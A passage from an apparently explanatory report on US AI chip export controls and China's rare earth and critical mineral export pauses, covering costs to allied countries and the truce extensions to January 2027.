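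Some of the costs fall on countries whose support Washington wants. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro have told customers in Southeast Asia they cannot ship servers already on order. Some data centres that had taken on Chinese customers reportedly want to get rid of their Nvidia processors, and lenders have paused financing for such projects.

Chatham House argues that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, all close allies, need a stable American policy to follow, but that one administration scrapped its predecessor's global licensing system and loosened some limits while Congress tried to tighten others. It thinks this unpredictability gives middle powers a reason to build AI infrastructure that the United States does not control. American Action Forum points out that when other governments' rules are looser than America's, their companies take the business that American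 companies lose.

### Rare earths and the truce

China's most powerful means of retaliation is its control over minerals. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, lasers and many electronic parts, and China refines most of the world's supply. China began restricting exports of some of them in April 2025, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026). In October 2025 it greatly widened the restrictions and added industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year.

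On 9 November 2026, a day before its pause on rare earth export curbs was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that both governments formalised the longer truce before another meeting between the two presidents. The American suspension of the affiliates rule now also ends on 10 January.

A separate set of Chinese restrictions covers minerals such as gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, some of which chipmakers use directly. The suspension of these restrictions was due to expire on 27 November. On 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) first says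 the pause runs "through 2027", which would be eleven months longer, but later gives the January date.

China made this second extension eight days after the United States published its rule on rented chips, so the rule did not immediately bring the mineral restrictions back. Chinese leaders may have valued the truce more than a response to the rule, or they may have wanted to save the threat for later. Extending the pauses by only two months at a time lets them renew the threat often.

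Mineral restrictions could do damage much faster than chip controls. Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026), an article first published by The Conversation, warns that their return could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. A factory that runs out of magnets stops within weeks, while a Chinese developer that loses its rented chips may release a weaker or later model a year later. The restrictions would also hurt China, because foreign buyers would have more reason to finance mines and refineries elsewhere, much as Chinese chipmakers turned to domestic toolmakers after the American controls. Unless the two governments extend the truce again, American companies could face the wider rare earth restrictions from 10 January, before the grace period for existing chip rentals to Chinese developers ends on 17 February.
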